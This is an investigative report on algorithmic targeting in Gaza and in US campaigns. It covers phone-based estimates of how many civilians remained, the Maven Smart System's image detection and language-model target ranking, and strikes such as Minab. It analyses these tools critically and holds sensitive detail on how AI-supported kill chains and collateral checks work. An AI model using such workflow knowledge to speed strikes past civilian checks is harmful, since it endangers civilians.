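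There is evidence that armed groups used protected sites. The IDF has published a list of weapons, tunnels and fighters that it says its troops found in or near schools. +972 Magazine's sources said Hamas deliberately ran tunnels under schools and hospitals. After a strike on the al-Taba'een school in August 2024, IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari said the military had watched an active military installation there for weeks, according to Ynet's *Hamas terrorists use Gaza schools as refuges, and refugees as human shields*. The UN agency that runs many of Gaza's schools said it could neither confirm nor deny such claims, the NZ Herald reported.

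Past military use of one school is weak evidence that another is in military use on a given day. Human Rights Watch (2025) knew of only seven school strikes after which the Israeli military had published names and photographs of the fighters it said were present. It checked the 17 names from one strike, on al-Sardi school in June 2024, and found that three of those named appeared to have died in earlier attacks. A plausible explanation is that the military's records still listed them as active.

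The organisation also investigated two strikes. On 27 July 2024, Israeli forces bombed the Khadija girls' school in Deir al-Balah, which housed about 4,000 displaced people and, according to a local hospital director, a field hospital. At least 15 people died. The military said it had struck a Hamas command centre but gave no details. UN investigators found that the military issued a warning before the second and third attacks but not before the first, which reportedly caused most of the casualties.

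The second strike, on 21 September 2024, killed at least 34 people, at least 21 of them children, at al-Zeitoun C school in Gaza City. The military announced that it had hit a command centre in a compound that used to be al-Falah school. Al-Falah is about 200 metres away, on the other side of a third school. Palestinian media reported a strike at al-Falah on the same day, so the announcement may have referred to that strike, or the military may have confused the two buildings. It never made a separate statement about al-Zeitoun C.

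Human Rights Watch found no sign of a military target at either school. Its evidence is limited because Israel did not let its researchers into Gaza and they relied on three witnesses, images and social media. A search of armed groups' online announcements would not necessarily reveal a secret command post. But the Israeli military did not answer the organization's questions, and only the military has the intelligence that could show whether there was a target at either school.

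Even if a command post were confirmed, either strike could still have been unlawful, because the rules on proportionality and warnings would also apply. One low-ranking fighter would be a very weak reason to strike a compound with thousands of people in it.

In 2026, the army began requiring the chief of staff's personal consent for every strike in Gaza, according to The Jerusalem Post. Previously, a division commander's consent had been enough. Troops can still respond to immediate threats. Ynet's *New Gaza restrictions* linked the halt in targeted killings to political negotiations, and neither report mentions faults in the targeting tools. The chief of staff may see only the same intelligence file as the officers below him.

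## Estimating from phone data how many civilians remained in Gaza

Before an Israeli officer could check a strike against a casualty ceiling, someone had to estimate how many civilians were in the building. Pre-war records of who lived where soon became unreliable. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Some left, some stayed, and many moved in with other families. By early December, nearly 1.9 million people, 85 percent of the population, had fled their homes, according to UN figures in MPR News' *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (2023).

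Israeli forces used mobile phone data to work out who remained in Gaza. The data helped them direct the evacuation and, according to intelligence officers, estimate how many people were inside buildings they planned to bomb.

### The evacuation map

Drawing on reports in the New York Times and other newspapers, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a digital map that the Israeli military showed journalists in October 2023. The map, displayed in an office in Beersheba, in southern Israel, divided Gaza into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. The system tracked more than a million phones. Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active subscriptions before the war, so the system covered nearly all of them. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, or roughly 2.2 for each phone.

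The system estimated a phone's position mainly from the cell towers it could reach. These positions are rough, but they can probably show that most phones have left a district. Officers told the journalists that the map influenced what forces could do in an area and which weapons they could use. +972 Magazine's Lavender article, which Green Social Thought republished, quotes Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha conceding to the New York Times that the system was imperfect, "but it gives you the information you need to make a decision".

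The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) reports that staff in the Beersheba room also used the map to protect civilians, telling them where to go by leaflet, phone call and text message. Up to 75 percent of residents had left the green zones. The blue zones, all in the south, held up to three times their normal population. An Israeli official said the evacuation orders had saved lives, which is plausible for people who left areas that Israel then attacked.

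By then the military had also published an interactive map with 623 zones, but few Gazans had the internet access to open it. Residents said the instructions were vague or contradictory. One day in December, leaflets told people in parts of eastern Khan Younis to flee to Rafah, and the next day new leaflets told them to stay inside known shelters and schools. A planner who assumed that the first leaflets had emptied the area would have missed the people who stayed as the new ones instructed.

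### From a district to a single house

Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that software combined the district figures with pre-war records to estimate the number of people in a house:

**Estimated people in the house = pre-war residents × share of the neighbourhood's population still there**

The software calculated how many people lived in a building before the war from the building's size and a list of its residents. It then compared current phone activity in the area with the pre-war level to estimate the share who remained. If half the neighbourhood seemed to have left, it counted a ten-person home as five people. Some of these estimates were not whole numbers.

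A soldier gave a similar account in a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. The soldier's unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. A percentage is a poor measure of danger because a tower with 200 pre-war residents would get a green light with 50 people still inside.

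The method was apparently still in use in 2025. Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine (*Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, 2025) that "green" meant 0 to 20 percent of residents remained, and that the system could count a ten-person home as two people. One of them, who had been in a part of Khan Younis that the tables marked green, said it clearly had not emptied. The military had not replied to the magazine by the time of publication.

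The pre-war number may have been wrong too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The files gave population figures, civilian movements and the number of attacks so far for each of the 620 blocks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the files, so the files do not prove that planners relied on the old census for individual strikes.

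### Why a correct average can fail for one house

In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 100 houses with ten residents each, half of the 1,000 people leave and the other 500 gather in the 20 sturdiest houses. The phone data correctly show that 500 people remain, but the formula assigns five to every house.

| Houses | People actually in each | Formula's estimate for each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full houses | 25 | 5 |
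| 80 empty houses | 0 | 5 |

The estimate gives exactly the right total but is wrong for every house. With a casualty ceiling of 20, a strike on a full house would pass because the estimate is five people, when the true number is 25.

These errors would cancel out if the army bombed houses at random. Four strikes in five would hit an empty house, and the average would be five deaths per strike, as predicted (assuming that everyone inside dies). But the army was looking for occupied houses. A militant who has stayed in the neighbourhood probably shelters where other people do, so a strike that hits him at home will usually hit one of the full houses. The formula therefore underestimates the number of civilians around him more consistently as the army gets better at locating him.

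The Gazan journalist Motaz Azaiza, quoted in Dawn, said a bombed house might hold 30, 40 or 50 people instead of 10 or 20 because displaced people had moved in with others. The formula's estimate for a house can exceed its number of pre-war residents only if the whole district is above its normal population, so it cannot account for a crowded house in a half-empty neighbourhood.

Statistical methods can estimate totals very accurately. In the Second World War, as Just Security recounts, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. Phone data might likewise give a good estimate of a district's population, but planners also needed to know how those people were distributed among its houses.

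### When phones disappear and people stay

Even the district total was doubtful, because phones could lose power or service. Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel. In late October 2023, as Israel expanded its ground operations, the telecom company Paltel reported "complete disruption" of mobile, landline and internet services, according to NewsNation's *Israel steps up air and ground attacks in Gaza*. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, published after more than a month of disruption, lists network damage and electricity cuts among the causes.

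In another invented example, a district had 1,000 active phones before the war, and the owners of 400 are still there. Half of those phones have no power, so the system detects only 200. It estimates that 20 percent of people remain instead of 40 percent, and counts a ten-person home as two people instead of four. Officers would presumably notice if every phone in Gaza disconnected at once, but they could more easily mistake a failure at one tower for an evacuation.

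| Source of error | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Power cuts and dead batteries | Too low |
| A damaged cell tower | Too low around that tower, and perhaps too high nearby if phones connect to another one |
| Several people sharing a phone after losing their own | Too low |
| Children and others without phones | Too low if they stay behind more often than phone owners |
| Phones that people leave behind, switched on | Too high |
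| An old census | Too low for families that have grown, too high for those that have shrunk or moved |

The soldier in the Washington Post investigation objected that the software ignored children without phones. Leaving them out causes no error if the software compares current phones with pre-war phones and children leave at the same rate as everyone else. But the people who stay are often those who find it hardest to leave. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that even areas Israel had long occupied still held elderly and disabled people, pregnant women, and orphans with nobody to help them leave. If the software instead compared the number of phones with the number of residents, the error would be much larger. At the pre-war rate of one phone for every 2.2 people, a district that nobody had left would appear to have about 45 percent of its residents remaining.

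Most of these errors make the estimate too low, and most probably grew as the war went on. Several resulted partly from Israel's attacks and blockade, so its planners had good reason to expect them.

### Expected and actual tolls

The obvious way to test the army's estimates is to compare the estimate for each strike with the number of people who died, but both figures are public for hardly any strikes. The military has not published its estimates, and +972 Magazine's sources said it did not check afterwards how many civilians it had killed. The table lists the cases with at least some evidence of both the estimate and the death toll.

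| Strike | What the army reportedly expected | What others counted |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Bureij refugee camp, 17 October 2023 | Approval for about 300 civilian deaths (intelligence source) | About 50 bodies on the first day of a five-day search (resident) |
| Shuja'iya, 2 December 2023 | More than 100 civilian deaths (officer B.) | Dozens of deaths, hundreds of people under rubble (the human rights group B'Tselem) |
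| Building in Beit Lahia, 29 October 2024 | No figure published; troops did not know it was a shelter (military official) | 129 to 254 civilian deaths, including some next door (Airwars) |
| School in Gaza, around May 2025 | An unpublished estimate of the people inside (+972 Magazine) | Three times as many civilian deaths as that estimate (+972 Magazine) |
| Al-Najjar family home, Khan Younis, May 2025 | No figure published; the army said the area had been evacuated | Ten deaths, nine of them children (+972 Magazine) |

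The school is the only case in which a source directly compared an estimate with a toll, and the magazine did not name the school or give either number. It is unclear whether the estimate came from phone data. The figure of 300 for al-Bureij may not have been a forecast, because it was the harm commanders were willing to accept to kill a Hamas brigade commander. In both early strikes, the army expected to kill a great many civilians and went ahead, so a more accurate count might have made no difference.

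In Khan Younis, a bomb hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and killed her husband and nine of her ten children. The army said it had targeted "suspects". If planners used the formula and assumed that 20 percent of residents remained, they would have counted this family of 12 as 2.4 people. No public evidence shows which estimate they used.

The best-documented case is the strike on a five-storey building in Beit Lahia. A survivor said that about 100 people normally lived there and more than 230 were inside that night, according to Airwars' file on the strike, *ISPT291024b*. Relatives gave a similar number in NPR's *One family, one attack, 132 names*. Gaza's health ministry initially reported more than 90 people killed or missing, according to the BBC's *Deadly Israeli strike targeted 'spotter' on Beit Lahia building's roof, official says* (2024).

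An Israeli official said the target was a man on the roof watching troops through binoculars. The official also said the strike was not meant to bring down the building (The Times of Israel, *IDF official*, 2024). The official disputed the toll and said the dead included known militants, but gave no detailed evidence. Because the strike was not planned in advance, staff may never have used the phone formula. If they had used it, and had believed that half the neighbourhood's residents had left, the estimate would have been about 50 people.

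The family had planned to obey an evacuation order for the area. In *A recent strike in Gaza was among the war's deadliest* (Estrin, 2024), Wassim Abu Nassar, a relative who survived, says they had packed their bags but shooting made it too dangerous to leave. That night, a strike on the house next door filled their stairwell with rubble and trapped almost everyone inside. A bomb destroyed their building at about four in the morning.

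### When staff checked the building itself

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time verifying how many people were in a house and recorded the number in the target's file. +972 Magazine's sources said the army largely abandoned this after 7 October 2023 and did not watch the homes to check the software's estimates. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. He said the army knew such errors could happen but used the model because it was faster.

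Practice varied, however. Two people told the Washington Post that software also analysed drone footage to count the civilians in an area. For some strikes, officers also used the phone hacking and tracing that Kingsley described. The soldier who objected to the formula thought a simpler option, phoning people to ask whether they were home, would have been more accurate but much slower.

At the reported early pace of about 430 targets a day, spending one hour checking each target would take 430 hours of work a day, or roughly 54 people on eight-hour shifts. Three hours per target would take about 160 people. The army's targeting centre had about 300 soldiers early in the war, according to the Washington Post, so such checks would have occupied a large part of its staff. People with the right skills and equipment may have been even scarcer. But many targets were not inhabited houses, and the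 army could also have struck fewer targets.

### Whether a rough estimate is enough

The duty to take feasible precautions does not require certainty. The Israeli military has not publicly defended the formula in legal terms. According to Just Security, it would probably argue that there may have been no practical way to get better information in the first days of the war, when a statistical estimate was better than none, and that Hamas made checking harder by operating among civilians. The article accepts that both arguments may hold in many cases.

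It nevertheless concludes that the practice was unlawful, because the duty applies to each strike. A general permission to bomb without seeking information that staff could reasonably obtain would breach that duty. The article also questions whether checking was impractical. Gaza is only about 25 miles long, and drones and border cameras watched it constantly. By the article's account, Israeli forces could observe any building within minutes. This probably overstates what cameras can show, since they cannot count people asleep indoors, though they could reveal washing on the roof and children at the door of a supposedly empty house.

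Israel's legal history supports the stricter view. In a ruling on targeted killings, its Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information. An Israeli commission examined the 2002 killing of Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh, in which 14 bystanders also died. It found that the attack might not have gone ahead if staff had devoted enough resources to assessing the expected civilian harm. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told +972 Magazine that relying on imprecise statistics could violate the duty of precaution.

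Whether an area estimate is good enough should depend on the target. If a rocket crew is about to fire from a courtyard, an area estimate may be all a commander can get in time. A low-ranking militant asleep at home usually poses no urgent threat, so delaying the strike to watch the house carries little risk. In that case, the formula is very hard to defend as a substitute for checking. The military says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually, but if its only evidence of who is inside is a district average, the assessment contains almost nothing about that particular house.

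The defence also weakened over time. American counterparts and people on their own side repeatedly warned senior officers that the method was inaccurate, according to media reports cited by Just Security. No treaty clearly requires an army to count the dead after a strike, but comparing even a sample of estimates with actual death tolls would have shown whether the formula worked, and staff could have done this without delaying any attacks.

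## The US Maven Smart System and the strikes it supported

Israeli staff in Gaza used separate tools to nominate targets, follow phones and estimate how many people remained. American staff now do much of the equivalent work on one screen in the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon publishes little about the system, so most of the known detail comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, officials' speeches, and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

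### Image recognition and the platform around it

"Maven" can refer to either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by training image-recognition models to search drone video. The Maven Smart System is the platform that grew out of it, with a map, data feeds and planning tools. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the image models supply one kind of data to the platform. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

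The term "AI-assisted" can describe a strike in which a neural network found the target in a video, or one in which a planner opened a ten-year-old facility record on a modern map. Accuracy figures normally describe Maven's image models, while claims that Maven supported a whole campaign normally describe the platform.

According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the training data consisted of at least 4 million human-labelled images of military objects such as warships. Early versions were unreliable even at identifying such objects. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation in The Intercept, reports that Manson found first-generation models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent.

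It is unclear whether "accurate" here means the share of detections that were right, which falls when the models mark false targets, or the share of real objects that the models found, which falls when they miss some. The models have probably improved a great deal since, but no current figure seems to be public.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

In 2024, Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources relevant to a target include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The platform puts them all on one map.

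When an image model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects the box and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. The software ranks them by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. It can also suggest munitions and a direction of attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The user then orders the strike and watches its effects in the same program.

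Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Making fewer transfers should reduce copying mistakes. A shared map might also have helped at Kunduz, where the gunship crew and the controller on the ground were talking about different buildings. However, the aircraft's data link had failed, so the crew might not have received the map. A user who never leaves the program also has fewer occasions to check where a detection came from, which could let errors through.

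Palantir added language models in late 2024, beginning with Anthropic's Claude. Klare describes a commander asking for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and getting a list ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can read the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Palantir's documents describe assistants that answer questions about files the user uploads. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models could find patterns over time in thousands of image detections.

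A ranked list of missile batteries can be only as accurate as the facility records it is based on. If a record is marked as out of date and the model's summary omits this, the commander is worse off than if he had read the record itself. Nobody seems to have published how often these tools make such mistakes in use, so their reliability has to be judged from experiments.

### How protected sites and civilians appear on the screen

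The platform can display locations from the no-strike list, according to *Project Maven*. Blue outlines mark no-strike zones and friendly forces, while yellow ones mark potential targets. A protected building missing from the list gets no outline.

Palantir has also built the Collateral Concern Check, which searches for protected sites near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of it. The software searches a circle around the proposed target for records of schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian places. It always searches the no-strike list, and commanders choose any other data to search, the radius, and how many times staff must run the check before a strike. It is unclear whether the check is a standard part of the Maven Smart System.

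A related Palantir program, Target Workbench, has an optional AI tool that looks for civilians in imagery and other data, including people passing through. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and confirmed ones can go into the Collateral Concern Check. This could fill a gap in the standard American casualty estimate, which leaves out passers-by. Palantir's engineers acknowledged that no-strike data can be out of date, and proposed adding phone locations, social media images and reports from aid workers. The phone data would introduce the errors that affected the Israeli estimates in Gaza.

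Letting users choose the search radius is a weakness. In a hypothetical case, a bomb is dangerous out to 150 metres and a clinic stands 130 metres from the target, but the user sets the search radius to 100 metres. The check misses the clinic, and the file still shows that staff completed it. Software could prevent this by setting the search radius according to the weapon's danger range, but whether Palantir's software does so is not public.

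What the platform does when it finds a conflict is also not public. It might only draw the blue outline and leave the user to decide what to do. It might show a warning that the user has to dismiss. Or it might block the target until an officer with the right authority releases it, in line with the 2015 no-strike rules. If it only displays the outline, staff could still overlook a match, as the headquarters did during the Kunduz strike. A block would stop such a strike, but troops under fire would need a way to override it.

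None of these designs would detect that a building recorded in the database as a barracks is really a school. Only the optional civilian detections might reveal the mistake, if someone had switched them on and a camera was covering the building during school hours.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

The first attempt to measure what happened to civilians when Maven arrived covers Somalia, where the United States had been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image models came into use in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base that housed American special forces. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

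Airwars compared the alleged US strikes it had recorded in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The table uses the figures that Bot Mutiny reports from The Intercept. Deaths per strike and the size of each change are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
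| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore due to more strikes, and 19 to a higher death rate per strike. The rate seems to have risen because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Roughly 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and more than 30 in the second, and these strikes killed an average of two to three civilians each in both periods.

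These figures cannot show that Maven caused the change. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The government loosened those rules, allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The looser rules took effect before Maven arrived, so they also applied during part of the "before" period.

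To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven's detections, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept concluded that there was no evidence that AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair response to claims that it had, but it does not show that AI increased harm or made targeting less accurate.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions at 91 to 167 over nearly 19 years. The comparison has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, so it probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. The official count is far lower. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command maintained its strikes and raids had killed or injured only two civilians in ten years, a woman and a child. The command had at first denied those deaths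 too. With only two recognised casualties in a decade, it has no useful data for judging whether a new tool made its strikes safer.

### A vehicle at Barisha

On the night of the October 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, a 35-year-old man named Barakat and two friends were travelling home through the Syrian village of Barisha after a day's work at an olive press. American special forces were attacking Baghdadi's compound about 300 metres away, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching it.

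*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat and two friends in their van. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review, opened after an NPR investigation. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

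If this account is right, the image model correctly detected a vehicle on the road. It could not show whether the people inside were fighters coming to help Baghdadi or labourers on their way home, so the commander had to decide that from other information. Even a perfectly accurate vehicle detector would have produced the same alert. Without a detector, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed.

The commander had reason to worry about reinforcements during a raid, and may have had only seconds to decide. But a vehicle first detected mid-raid needs more verification, because nobody has been watching it and nobody knows where it came from or where it is going.

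### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three people. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the command had been "using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, describes her comment as the US military's first public statement linking Maven to particular strikes.

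One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. Other reports said that the strikes also hit people and facilities that the law protects, killing up to five medical workers from an Iranian-backed militia and damaging a field hospital.

The US military took months to acknowledge any civilian harm. In late 2024 it reported that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's copy of an article from The Independent. In July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man. A January 2025 condolence letter to al-Rawi's brother did not mention the circumstances of the strike. The family says it received no compensation from the military.

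When the reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers make sense together only if the investigators did not look at the software. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. If this assessment was similar, the lack of any "indication" is not evidence that AI was uninvolved.

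There is no good evidence that it caused the death either. An image model may have picked out the car, correctly or not, but al-Rawi was a bystander, so the failure may equally have been in the check for people nearby. The main problem is the lack of a record linking each strike to the detection or report that began it. Without that record, the command cannot work out how often its image models lead to mistakes, and it cannot correct them.

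### How fast the strikes came in Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and put the platform to much heavier use. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

On 8 April, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to Klare, these included more than 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Factories are among the harder cases to judge because many have both civilian and military uses.

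The essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for a total of 13,500 American strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven. One target may need several strikes, so the number of strikes need not match the number of targets, but the two totals are close enough to be compatible. "Supported" could mean anything from detection by AI to display on the shared map. Officials have not disclosed whether Maven had any part in the strike on the Minab school on the first day.

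The American average in Iran was lower than Israel's early pace of about 430 targets a day in Gaza, a far smaller territory. But someone still needed to check what each target was.

CSIS says the opening day's total was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which would put the old limit at about 100 targets a day, but it does not explain how it made that comparison. The first day of a planned war is a poor test of software, because staff can prepare targets for months beforehand and the number struck also depends on the available missiles and aircraft. The later drop to 300 to 500 targets a day fits this explanation.

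Other claims about speed use different measures. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports her figures as a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency responsible for Maven's image models, spoke of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, but he included decisions to dismiss a target.

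If the platform really could process 5,000 targets a day, it could have processed every target in the 38-day campaign in under three days. Something else must then have limited the pace, probably weapons, aircraft or human approval. That weakens the excuse that there was no time to check old records, at least for fixed targets that staff had chosen in advance.

### Whether speed leaves more time for judgement

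The Pentagon and Palantir argue that processing data faster helps people make better decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war. Analysts at CSIS think Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of analysis.

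One argument for tools like Maven is that if software collects the data, people should have far more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, gives the most concrete version. He said that before these tools, staff spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion depends on the pace commanders demand. Suppose a batch of targets used to take 100 hours, with 97 for collecting data and three for analysis, and the software cuts collection time by 90 percent, to 9.7 hours. Staff who keep to the old pace now have about 90 hours for analysis. If their commander wants the batch ten times as fast, they have ten hours, which leaves 18 minutes for analysis. To keep their original three hours at that pace, they would need the software to cut collection time by about 93 percent.

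The Pentagon's favourite example of the Maven Smart System's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At the average pace in Iran, 20 people working eight hours a day would have 28 minutes of one person's time for each target, while 2,000 people would have almost 47 hours. The number of people who checked targets for Iran is not public, and the exercises measured output, not how many of the targets were correct.

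Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is already eroding, according to GZERO Media. Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties, but she saw a tension between its speed and the need to assess who is present. An unnamed Pentagon official said, "When you're using speed to your advantage, there's a much higher risk for civilians".

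David Deptula, the retired general who criticised casualty ceilings of zero, welcomes such tools. He said that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because restrictions sometimes required certainty of no collateral damage. Better software might provide that assurance sooner. But Deptula said he would not use these tools in a war with China, where forces might have to strike thousands of targets a day. If other commanders agree, they would drop the civilian checks in the kind of war where the targeting software ran fastest.

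The evidence supports a limited version of the Pentagon's case. Maven probably saves a great deal of clerical work, and staff could use some of the time saved to verify what a building is. Officials have published many figures on targets struck and reductions in the staff needed, but apparently none on how long anyone spent reviewing a target or how many proposed targets they rejected.

### Where the platform stands now

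In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", an established programme in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that the change is complete. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command uses it, Manson told Tech Policy Press, and the Pentagon is extending it to the National Guard Bureau. Stanley said it has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). As those systems disappear, staff have fewer independent sources for checking a doubtful record.

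It is less clear which language model the platform now uses. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and insisted on keeping its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A new model may make different mistakes, so the Pentagon would have to repeat any tests it had done with Claude.

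US allies are buying the platform too. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026. Each new user will need good local records of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which do not come with the software.

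## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were in class. As of July, it was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press reconstruction *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and American records still listed the school building as part of that base.

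The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released the findings. Most public knowledge therefore comes from anonymous officials, commercial satellite images and a UN inquiry whose letters the US government did not answer. The accounts agree that the record was out of date, but differ on who should have noticed and how much the Maven Smart System contributed.

### Missiles and death tolls

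The weapon was the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States and a few of its allies own. Neither Iran nor Israel has any, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the school, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Bloomberg, which spoke to officials from the Pentagon's inquiry, later reported that two missiles struck the school and its grounds. Bloomberg's figure is relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, but the Ukrainian news site Focus gives the same number in its summary of Bloomberg's report.

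President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. But within a week, the first two stages of the US military's own damage assessment pointed to an American strike, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. By mid-September, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

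Most later death tolls were lower than the early ones, such as those given in March by UN News (2026) and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children among them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, March | More than 168 | The vast majority, all girls | UN News |
| International Commission of Jurists, March | At least 175 | Most, mainly girls | International Commission of Jurists |
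| Iranian state media, in AP's version | 168 | Most | Naharnet |
| Iranian state media, in CNN's version | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Erfan |

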